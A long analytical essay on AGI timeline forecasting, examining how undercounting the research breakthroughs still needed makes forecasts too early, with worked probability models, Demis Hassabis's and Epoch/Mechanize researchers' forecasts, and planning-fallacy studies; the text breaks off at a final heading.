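# Underestimating how many research breakthroughs are still needed: a bias in AI forecasts and how to correct for it

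## Forecasting AI by counting the breakthroughs still missing

People who forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive often begin by listing what nobody has invented yet. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in ways that matter a lot. These forecasters ask what today's systems cannot do, guess how many new ideas would fix that and how long such ideas take to find, and then estimate a date. If the list leaves something out, the date will usually be too early.

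Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, often gives both a count of the breakthroughs still missing and a date for AGI. On 4 December 2025 he said in San Francisco that AGI was five to ten years away. He guessed that it would take bigger versions of current models plus "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He said these would be on the level of the transformer, the neural network design under today's language models, or of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ten months later he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer".

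To tell whether one of the missing breakthroughs had been found in the meantime, we need to define some terms. A *breakthrough* is a new idea or method without which the goal would stay out of reach. No amount of extra effort or computing power spent on known methods counts as one. The *step count* is a forecaster's estimate of how many breakthroughs are still to come, so Hassabis's step count in December 2025 was one or two. A *hidden step* is a breakthrough that the goal requires but the forecaster has not listed. Forecasters can't identify their own hidden steps at the time, but these become apparent later, when researchers have solved everything on the list and still haven't reached the goal.

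A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, ideally a probability distribution over dates. "Five to ten years" is a rough timeline because it leaves open how much probability lies outside the range. Forecasting from a list of remaining steps is taking an *inside view*, which means relying on the details of the case. Taking the *outside view* means relying instead on how similar cases turned out, such as how long past researchers waited when they thought they were an idea or two short of a goal.

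### Hassabis's counts and dates

In January 2025 Hassabis told an interviewer about five gaps in the models of the day. They lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a long task into nested sub-tasks) and long-term memory, they were strong in some areas but oddly weak in others, and they could not come up with their own scientific hypotheses. He thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, reported the same month that Hassabis expected no laboratory to reach AGI that year.

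By December the five gaps had become one or two breakthroughs. The change is smaller than it looks, because a gap in what models can do is not the same as a missing idea. One idea might close three gaps, or one gap might take three ideas. Hassabis switches between counting gaps and counting ideas. At Davos in January 2026 he repeated the "one or two" to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, and gave examples such as continual learning (a model that keeps learning after its release), better memory, more efficient context windows (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. Later in the same conversation he called world models, which predict how physical scenes unfold, essential for AGI. He also said that robots were still far from human physical skill and that current systems were nowhere near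 inventing a new theory of physics. That makes seven gaps, some of them overlapping. One or two ideas may still be enough to close most of them, but he did not say which ideas those might be.

Hassabis's list kept changing through 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* summarises a spring podcast in which he listed continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory architectures and greater consistency. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI would differ from present models by thinking consistently and offering original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). He named the same two gaps at MIT on 3 December 2026, in a talk published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). Both were already on the list from January 2025.

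The table lists these counts beside his dates. It adds two forecasts, one from a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos and one from a May 2026 talk at Stanford transcribed by McDowell (2026).

| When | Named as missing | Forecast | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | five gaps | three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | an interview |
| December 2025 | one or two breakthroughs | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 | Axios |
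| January 2026 | one or two breakthroughs | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| January 2026 | one or two ingredients | 50% by the end of the decade | half the probability by 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| Spring 2026 | four advances | "very good chance" within five years | by 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | some "extra things" | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
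| October 2026 | two qualities | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | InternetUA |
| December 2026 | two gaps | a few years | | 虎嗅网 |

His forecast date did not move in step with the number of breakthroughs he listed as missing. During 2025 the list got shorter, or at least no longer, but the date moved three to six years later. Over the next ten months the number of missing breakthroughs stayed at about two, depending on how one counts, and the date moved earlier again. The window he gave in October 2026 fits inside the one he gave in January 2025.

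DeepMind's original twenty-year plan would explain most of the table more simply. Hassabis told the MIT audience that DeepMind started in 2010 with this plan and is roughly on schedule, and The Decoder traces the twenty years to a prediction by his co-founder Shane Legg. The plan would end in 2030, and every dated row either includes that year or comes within about a year of it.

His own explanations for the shorter dates do not include the arrival of a listed breakthrough either. In May he attributed them to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). For the October forecast, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs. Hunt calls the technical reason an open question. Part of the change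 also comes from time passing. The press reported a drop from "three to five years" to "two to three", but five months had passed since the Stanford talk, so the middle of his range moved only about a year earlier.

The two Davos rows do not quite match, since a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade puts half the probability before a range of five to ten years begins. These are spoken answers to interviewers, and people round, so the figures should not be read too precisely. Still, Hassabis is about as careful a public forecaster as the large laboratories have, and on this record he seems to use his count of missing breakthroughs more to describe the state of research than to calculate a date.

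### Longer lists and shorter ones

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known proponent of a longer list of missing breakthroughs. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world, have no lasting memory, and cannot really reason or plan, and that training larger models to predict text will not fix this. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches a replacement with six modules. One is a world model that predicts the results of actions. Another, the configurator, sets up the other modules for the task at hand, but the paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into sub-goals.

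Much of this is on Hassabis's list too, but he and LeCun disagree about what the field has already achieved. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models (general-purpose models such as Gemini) would be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the whole of it. He rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. If LeCun is right, much of the recent progress was on the wrong kind of system, and a forecaster who counts the missing breakthroughs from today's chatbots is using the wrong starting point.

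Many researchers shared at least the milder doubt. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most of the respondents were academics. The figure is weaker support for long timelines than it seems, though people often cite it for that purpose. Someone who expects one modest missing idea gives the same answer as someone who expects twenty, so the survey doesn't measure how many breakthroughs respondents thought were missing, beyond at least one. The answers also predate the agents that Hassabis cited in 2026 as his reason for confidence.

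By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a loop in the World Economic Forum discussion in which models that are good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation of models, which then do the same faster. He found it hard to see how this could take longer than a few years. The obstacles he named were chips, chip manufacturing and training time, none of which is a missing idea. Hassabis was less sure that the loop could run without people, partly because checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require a slow experiment.

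Amodei's argument can hold even if the list of missing breakthroughs is long. If models can do the research, they can also find the hidden steps, and they may get through a long list quickly. So a forecaster can agree with LeCun about how much is missing and with Amodei about the date.

### What counts as one step

All of these counts depend on how finely the forecaster divides the work. Hassabis named his unit, which most people do not, but even that unit can be divided, as the transformer shows. Google researchers published it in 2017, and most histories would count it as one breakthrough. But it drew on several earlier ones. Attention, which lets a network give some words in its input more weight than others, came out of research on machine translation in 2014. Residual connections, shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable, came from image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation,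 which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, followed in 2016. The 2017 paper combined these, ran several attention operations side by side and dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier designs. The transformer could therefore count as one step, four, or more. AlphaGo can be divided in the same way, since Hassabis describes it as neural networks combined with Monte Carlo tree search, an older method for exploring possible moves by sampling them.

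Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2014 had said that fluent conversation with a computer was one breakthrough away. Someone who counts the transformer as a single step could call that about right. Someone who counts its parts would find at least four steps, and would add reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), which Hassabis credits alongside the transformer for turning language models into products. This second person would conclude from the same history that the forecaster had missed most of the steps.

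To show that forecasters undercount breakthroughs, we need a rule for what counts as one, fixed before anyone looks at the outcome. The same rule has to apply to the forecaster's list, the steps that turned out to be necessary, and the past pace of discovery, if the forecaster uses one. If the rule is applied consistently, how finely it divides the steps hardly affects the date, because somebody who splits every step into three counts three times as many remaining steps but also three times as many completed per decade. But unsolved problems are easy to count more coarsely than solved ones. "Continual learning" takes up one line on a list while nobody has built it, and may look like five papers once somebody has. A forecaster who counts future steps coarsely and past steps finely will get a date that is too early, even if the list is complete.

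It is also hard to tell whether an idea was needed. Under the strict definition, a breakthrough is an idea without which the goal could not be reached. Researchers have since built capable language models on designs other than the transformer, such as state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every word with every other. If one of these could have reached the same goal with somewhat more computing power, then the transformer saved time and money but was not strictly a breakthrough. In practice, forecasters can at best ask whether the goal would have stayed out of reach for a long time without the idea, and accept that some borderline cases will be disputed.

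### Three ways to be too early

A forecast date can be too early even when the forecaster counted the remaining breakthroughs correctly. A forecaster might expect two more breakthroughs, one every three years, and so predict AGI in six years, when it actually takes twelve. There may have been four breakthroughs left, two of which the forecaster didn't foresee. There may have been only two, but each took six years, so the forecaster had the rate wrong. Or both may have arrived on schedule and produced what the forecaster had described, but everyone then noticed that this fell well short of matching people, so the forecaster's definition of AGI was too easy to meet. The forecaster undercounted only in the first case, and the missed date alone doesn't show which of the three happened.

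The rate of breakthroughs is hard to estimate in Hassabis's case because his two examples of a big enough one date from 2016 and 2017. Counting any others of that size since then raises the same problem as counting the ones still missing.

The number of breakthroughs still missing depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Hassabis wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including those of an Einstein or a Mozart, and he added physical skill when speaking to Kantrowitz. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system gets only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and has to derive Einstein's papers of 1905, including the one on special relativity. The same article mentions in passing that a rival's AGI had already arrived the month before. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, gives a less demanding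 working definition from one of its expert councils, under which AGI is a system that can do tasks that require human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. Larsen thinks some systems already do this to some extent.

The list of missing breakthroughs depends on how the goal is defined. It needs to include robotics only if the goal includes physical skill as well as digital work. A change in definition may partly explain why Hassabis's forecast shortened. In January 2026, he said five to ten years, with physical skill included. In October, he said two to three, and Hunt reports that the definition was the full cognitive range of the human brain. If Hassabis had dropped physical skill from the definition by then, some of the difference came from an easier goal.

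## From a number of breakthroughs to a date

Suppose a forecaster has chosen a definition of AGI and thinks it needs n more breakthroughs. To get a date, they also need to estimate r, the number of breakthroughs researchers make per year. The simplest estimate of the time remaining is n/r years. At one breakthrough every three years, two take six years and five take fifteen, so a forecaster who lists two when AGI needs five will be nine years too early on average.

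The division is right only if the list of steps is complete and researchers find them one after another at a steady pace. Any of these assumptions can be false. In some cases the nine years shrink to almost nothing, and in others the problem gets worse.

### Steps in sequence

Even under those assumptions, n/r is only an average. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and the usual way to model irregular arrivals is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a breakthrough next month is always the same, however long researchers have already waited. The time until n breakthroughs have arrived then follows a gamma distribution (statisticians call it an Erlang distribution when n is a whole number). Its mean is n/r and its standard deviation is √n/r. The chance of reaching the goal within t years is one minus the chance that fewer than n breakthroughs have arrived by then:

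P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

Over five years, at a rate of one breakthrough every three years, rt is 5/3 and e^(−5/3) is about 0.189. If two steps are needed, the bracket is 1 + 5/3 and the chance of completing both in that time is 50%. If five steps are needed, the bracket is 5.15 and the chance of completing them all is 3%.

| Steps needed | Mean wait | Middle 80% of outcomes | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
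|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 0.3 to 6.9 years | 81% | 96% |
| 2 | 6 years | 1.6 to 11.7 years | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 9 years | 3.3 to 16.0 years | 23% | 65% |
| 5 | 15 years | 7.3 to 24.0 years | 3% | 24% |

Overlooking steps distorts a forecast's near-term probabilities far more than its average wait. Going from two steps to five multiplies the mean wait by two and a half, but it divides the chance of success within five years by about eighteen. An undercount therefore matters more to someone who mainly wants to know whether AGI will arrive before 2032 than to someone who wants a rough central date.

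The ranges are also very wide. Even if a forecaster is right that two steps remain and right about the rate, there is a 15% chance that the steps will take more than ten years. So a forecast date can be too early through bad luck alone, and one missed date is weak evidence that the forecaster overlooked a step.

The two-step row matches Hassabis's Davos forecast of one or two missing ingredients and a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, about five years away. He didn't state a rate, so the match may be a coincidence. His range of five to ten years, given the same month, fits less well, since it has only a 35% probability in that row.

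### Parallel work and other routes

Researchers can work on an AI's planning before they have improved its memory. If separate teams work on all the steps at once, they reach the goal when the slowest team finishes. If each step takes three years on average, the mean wait is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) years, which is 4.5 years for two steps and about 6.9 for five. Three missed steps then add a little over two years, instead of the nine they would add if the steps were done in sequence, and the chance of finishing five steps within five years rises from 3% to 35%.

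A 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, includes a forecast of this kind for whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. The forecaster estimates separate dates for sufficient hardware, a project with the money to buy it, good enough brain scans and good enough neuroscience, then takes the latest. Epoch AI's main complaint is that the forecaster treats the four as independent, when better scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience.

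Working on the steps in parallel saves time only if there are enough researchers. If a fixed number of researchers split up among the five steps, each step goes more slowly. Together they still make one breakthrough every three years, so the five steps again take fifteen years.

Researchers also can't start early on a step they haven't noticed. Suppose teams work on two listed steps in parallel, finish both, and then discover three more, which they also work on in parallel. The mean wait is 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 years. If they discover the three extra steps one at a time, each after solving the last, the mean wait is 13.5 years. If all five steps had been listed from the start, it would have been 6.9 years. A hidden step can therefore add more delay than a listed one of the same difficulty.

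Having alternative routes to the goal makes the expected date earlier, because only one has to succeed. If two independent routes of five steps each are both pursued at full speed, the first is finished after 11.3 years on average, compared with 15 years for a single route. With two steps each, the averages are 3.75 and six years. Forecasters can overlook a shortcut as well as an obstacle, so even a complete list of the steps on one route may give too late a date. But routes often share obstacles. If LeCun's proposed architecture and today's language models both need continual learning, having two routes saves no time on that step.

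### When the pace changes

The assumption that matters most is the steady rate. Suppose it starts at one breakthrough every three years and then doubles every year, perhaps because AI systems do more and more of the research. With a doubling time of d years, the expected number of breakthroughs found by time t is

(rd / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Setting this equal to n and solving for t gives d × log₂(1 + n ln 2 / (rd)). With yearly doubling, the expected total reaches two after about 2.4 years and five after about 3.5, so the three missed steps now add about one year. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth, and for a rate that falls because researchers found the easy ideas first.

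| Rate of breakthroughs | Expected total reaches two | Expected total reaches five | Cost of three missed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves every 10 years | 7.8 years | never | unlimited |
| constant | 6 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| doubles every 10 years | 5.0 years | 10.3 years | 5.3 years |
| doubles every 3 years | 3.8 years | 6.5 years | 2.7 years |
| doubles every year | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |

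In the top row, the expected number of breakthroughs levels off at 4.8, just short of the five the goal needs. The field would still have about a 53% chance of eventually finding a fifth, but a forecaster who missed three of the five would have predicted about eight years for a problem the field may never solve.

If the rate of breakthroughs instead doubles every year, twenty missing breakthroughs would take only about five and a half years, against sixty at a constant rate. This quantifies Amodei's position at Davos. If two forecasters disagree about the growth rate, agreeing on which breakthroughs are missing will not reconcile their dates.

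There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but breakthroughs are easier to count in mathematics, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined several such lists in its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). AI had helped to solve three of the listed problems that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. Stronger evidence came in December, when a LessWrong post by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

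A jump like that is far steeper than yearly doubling, but it doesn't carry over directly to AI research. Unlike a proof, a new training method usually needs experiments on expensive chips, and faster thinking doesn't supply more of them.

### Steps that are not on the list

So far we have assumed that the number of steps is known. To allow for unnoticed steps, suppose that the forecaster notices and lists each needed step with probability p, independently of the others. If p is one half, the obvious guess is that the forecaster has missed as many steps as they listed, so two for a list of two and six for a list of six.

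That guess can be wrong. Suppose the total number of steps follows a Poisson distribution whose mean, μ, the forecaster knows. Then the numbers of listed and hidden steps follow independent Poisson distributions with means pμ and (1 − p)μ. With μ = 4 and p = 0.5, the forecaster should expect two hidden steps however many steps are listed.

This sounds odd, since a long list surely suggests a hard problem. It does in practice, because nobody knows μ, and a long list is evidence that μ is large. To put that into the model, give μ its own distribution. A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b is convenient, and its mean is a/b. Once the forecaster has listed k steps, the distribution of μ becomes a gamma with shape a + k and rate b + p, and the expected number of hidden steps is

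(1 − p)(a + k) / (b + p)

If a = 2, b = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the forecaster starts out expecting four steps but is very unsure. A list of two steps then implies two hidden steps, and a list of six implies four. The longer list implies more hidden steps, but fewer than the obvious guess of six.

Under this formula, the right way to correct a count depends on how much the forecaster knew about μ before making the list. If μ is known, the forecaster should add the same allowance for unknown steps to every list. If the forecaster knew almost nothing about μ (a and b near zero), they should multiply the number of listed steps by 1/p. With the values above, the expected total is 1 + 1.5k, so the forecaster should combine the two corrections.

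With two listed steps, two expected hidden ones and the same constant rate as before, the mean wait doubles from six years to twelve. The chance of success within five years falls from 50% to 18%. A forecaster who replaced two steps with four would get 9%, which is too low. Although the expected number of hidden steps is two, there is a 20% chance that there are none, and much of the near-term probability comes from that case. Corrections that add a fixed number of steps therefore tend to lower the near-term probability too much.

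The weak point is p, because a list contains no information about the share of steps it leaves out. The value has to come from other evidence, such as old lists for goals people have since reached. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.25, with the other values unchanged, raises the number of hidden steps implied by a list of two from 0.6 to four.

The value of p also probably varies between steps. Steps that become visible only after other discoveries are harder to list, so p is probably lower for more distant goals. People may also miss steps in groups, because one overlooked problem can hide several others. The number of hidden steps would then vary more than the model allows, and both complete lists and badly incomplete ones would be more common.

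### The insights model

The Median Group, a small research group, built a forecast of this type in the late 2010s. The forecast treats AI progress as an accumulation of insights, meaning advances that improve what a system can do without using more resources. This is close to the definition of a breakthrough used here. The group collected past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 neural network design for handling long sequences, and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945.

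The model's user guesses what share of the needed insights researchers have already found, or gives a probability distribution over that share, without having to name the missing insights. The line then gives the time to find the rest.

If the line starts near zero in 1945, the number of insights cancels out. Someone who thinks the field has found a share f of the insights it needs must expect the rest to take (1 − f)/f times as long as the work so far. By 2023, 78 years had passed. A user who thought the field was halfway there would get a date of about 2101, and one who thought it was 90% of the way would get about 2032. The date depends on f, which the historical data can't supply.

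Users without a guess of their own can use the model's Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. Epoch AI interpreted the result as a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. Some figures in Epoch AI's review are its own interpolations.

If the Pareto curve describes the ratio of all needed insights to those already found, and time is measured from 2019, an exponent of one quarter gives 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 17% by 2100, close to Epoch AI's figures. These settings are inferred from those figures, so the model's actual settings may differ. With that exponent, a user who accepted the default was accepting a median estimate of about fifteen hidden or unsolved insights for every one already found.

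Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 0.03 when they divided their trust among five formal models. They gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, a forecast based on how much computation brains and evolution have used and when developers could afford that much. They gave another 0.28 to semi-informative priors, which start from how long the field has tried without success. The staff chose these weights by judgment and did not derive them from tests of the models.

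The specific objection was that the straight line could be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing budgets make discovery faster. Epoch AI also thought that the long tails of the outside-view models most likely represented futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. In its review, the outside-view models generally gave later dates than the inside-view ones, which extrapolate from trends already understood.

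The insights model's forecast for 2030 can't be checked yet, but the model has aged badly because its historical trend doesn't reflect what AI systems have learned to do. At the historical pace, the three years after the review added only about 4% to the stock of insights, and that figure would be the same whether AI systems had learned nothing new in that time or had learned to do most jobs. A user could raise f in response to recent progress, but the forecast would then depend mostly on the user's judgement and very little on the historical trend. The model will probably remain useful for showing how much a date depends on a guess about f that most forecasters never write down.

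### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from past gains

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a much shorter list of larger steps. Both had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. In April 2025 they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why they expected AGI later than most people in San Francisco. Erdil put AI that can do literally everything a remote worker can at around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years, or 20%, sooner.

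Besiroglu counted about one big gain in AI capability every three years over the previous decade. AI systems had mastered complex games such as Go between 2015 and 2020, then acquired sophisticated language, and then perhaps abstract reasoning, including coding and mathematics. He suggested that they still lacked abilities such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does.

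Three missing gains at one every three years would take nine years, which points to 2034 rather than 2045. The rest of the delay comes from limits on computing power. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the period of the past gains, so Besiroglu also put the pace at one gain per three orders of magnitude. He thought there might be only three or four orders left before data centres, energy and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At that pace, this is enough for about one more gain, after which progress would have to slow unless the economy grew much faster.

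The forecast date depends heavily on whether breakthroughs come with time and effort or with computing power, and three gains are too few to show which. If they come with computing power, a slowdown in chips delays all of them; otherwise, the calendar is the better guide. Erdil argued for computing power. He said that someone trying ten or fifteen years earlier to predict which software ideas would matter now probably wouldn't even have thought of the right kind, because the relevant experiments only became possible with much larger computers. His argument is also a reason to expect hidden steps.

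Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. With three gains in ten years, the Poisson model gives a 90% confidence interval for the true rate of about one gain every twelve years to one every 1.3 years.

Patel objected that turning a text predictor into a chatbot had taken perhaps 1% more computing power, and that training it to reason seemed similar. Long-term agency, he argued, might also be a small addition to existing models. Besiroglu replied that reasoning only looks easy in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training data and much cheaper ways to run a model, none of which researchers had. Agency might look just as simple in a few years and still take years of supporting work. Erdil added that AlphaGo had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, until people tried to apply its methods to mathematics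 and got little from them.

Besiroglu's reply answers Patel well, but it makes his own count harder to interpret. If reasoning needed half a dozen supporting advances, then one gain in capability contains many breakthroughs, and we can't tell from three missing gains how many ideas are missing. He rightly uses the same coarse unit for his rate as for his list, but there is no clear way to tell when the list is complete. He offered his three gains as possibilities, and Erdil thought that jobs in general need more separate skills than optimists assume.

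In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published nine days after the interview, Erdil (2025) gave a version of the case that doesn't count gains. Erdil put the world's wages for work that could be done remotely at roughly 20 trillion dollars a year. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance of it within ten. Three steps at a rate of one every three years would have given a 65% chance within ten. As with Hassabis, the list of missing capabilities seems to be more a description of the forecast than the basis for it.

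### How the argument has fared

Erdil's own estimate was getting shorter before 2026. In Erdil and Barnett, a podcast recorded at Epoch AI in early 2025, he recalled saying in November 2023 that AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away. By the time of the podcast his estimate was 30 years, and in April it was 20 years. He had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and about the leading laboratories' revenue. Matthew Barnett, a colleague with much shorter timelines, asked why he didn't make the whole change at once if every revision went in the same direction. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his estimate often enough to conclude that he was biased.

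FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the published forecasts of well-known researchers. These forecasts generally shifted towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu named as an exception because his moved later for a while. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in the comparison who changed their estimate moved it earlier.

Erdil also made a smaller, more easily checked prediction when he told Patel that AI systems would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. He meant this as a concession, since he thought booking flights was a tiny part of anyone's job. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that follows AI closely, reports that the reasoning models of 2025 got much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but that this didn't suddenly enable them to book a flight or organise an event. So Erdil may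 have been slightly too optimistic about that task, but his broader claim that skill at reasoning would not by itself lead to general agency held up well that year.

His view of mathematics has held up less well. In April 2025 he said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that a human mathematician would find even slightly interesting, and he took this as a sign that the models lacked creativity. An OpenAI model has since disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* quotes the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers as writing that no earlier AI proof had come close to its standard. A disproof isn't a new concept, so it doesn't strictly refute his remark, but anyone who thought mathematical creativity was a distant step should now expect it much sooner.

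Long tasks were on Besiroglu's list of missing gains, and the evidence on them is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that AI systems can often complete very large programming jobs if the result is easy to check. The post raises its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. But Besiroglu wanted to see long tasks done outside specific software environments, such as an AI playing a newly released video game to the end with no guides to learn from.

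80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* concludes that AI models still struggle with complex real-world work. It reviews experiments in which AI agents run simulated vending machines, organise live events, or manage a real café and shop, including the staff, suppliers and paperwork. It describes why models do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

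Counting long software tasks as a complete gain, which is generous, gives one gain in the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026. At Besiroglu's constant pace of one gain every three years, the chance of at least one in that period was 43%. If the pace had started at that rate and doubled every year, the chance would have been 65%. At least one gain is only about 1.5 times as likely under the faster pace, so someone who found the 2045 date convincing in 2025 would need other evidence, such as the speed of the mathematical results, to give it up.

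## Why people leave steps out of their estimates

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people plan and have found several ways plans come out too short. Their work gives some evidence about what forecasters leave off their lists. Participants predicted when they would hand in a thesis, or judged why a car wouldn't start or what was wrong with a patient. In many cases the researchers could measure how far off people were, which nobody can do yet for AGI forecasts.

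Some of these mechanisms make people leave out steps, while others make them allow too little time for steps they have already listed.

### Planning from a scenario

People usually predict how long a project will take by imagining how they will do it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argued that this leads to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster than similar past projects did. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long their work will take even after a long history of missing their schedules, and often when they are penalized for it.

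In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, yet his own estimate minutes earlier had been about the same as everyone else's. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team carried on as if nothing had happened, and the book took another eight years.

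Kahneman blames the delays on unforeseeable events, including divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy. He also thinks the team had written the easier chapters first. None of these problems involved a missing breakthrough, since people already knew how to write a textbook. The story therefore mainly shows people allowing too little time for known steps, although it sounds like a warning about hidden ones. It is also a single case, the figures for other teams came from one man's memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's range a fluke.

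For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students in Canada, all close to finishing an honours thesis, when they would submit it. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met their own best estimate. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

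The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). A forecaster can have the planning fallacy and still be good at judging which of two projects will finish first.

In another of their experiments, students said their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Of these thoughts, 71% were about plans for the work, 3% about future problems and 1% about past problems. If people forecast AGI in the same way, they will picture continual learning, then better planning, then AGI, and give little thought to what else might be in the way. So planning from a scenario should make people leave out steps as well as underestimate the time each one takes. We can't tell from the thesis dates how much each mistake contributed to the error.

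The percentages make the link between these thoughts and the errors look stronger than it is. Students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the others, though so few mentioned it that this was a weak test. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* offers a different explanation, that people misremember how long earlier tasks took. According to that review, factors that distort memories of past durations distort predictions in the same way. An AI forecaster with this problem would remember past breakthroughs as coming faster than they did, and so could count the remaining steps correctly but still expect them to come too quickly.

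Buehler and colleagues also asked students to explain a time when they had finished late and a time when a friend had. The students gave more temporary and specific causes for their own lateness than for the friend's. This would explain how people can remember missing many dates and still trust their next estimate. A researcher whose earlier AGI date has passed could, for example, blame a shortage of chips and conclude that the old error has no bearing on the new forecast.

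Other researchers have found underestimation many times since, and *Backward planning* lists examples from personal, academic and paid work. But *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree about whether people underestimate in general. Predicting how many minutes a task will take is different from predicting the date it will be done, which also depends on interruptions and other commitments. AGI timelines are predictions of the second kind.

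In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) collected estimates from nine surgeons for 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3%, but they estimated their own operating time accurately, so the error came from the work around it. An AI researcher who knows one part of the field well may similarly underestimate the time needed for the parts other people work on.

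At least one attempt to replicate a result in this literature has failed, as Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) report in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. The attempt tested a remedy in which students list reasons why they might do badly in an exam, so its failure is not evidence against the bias itself.

### What is missing from the list

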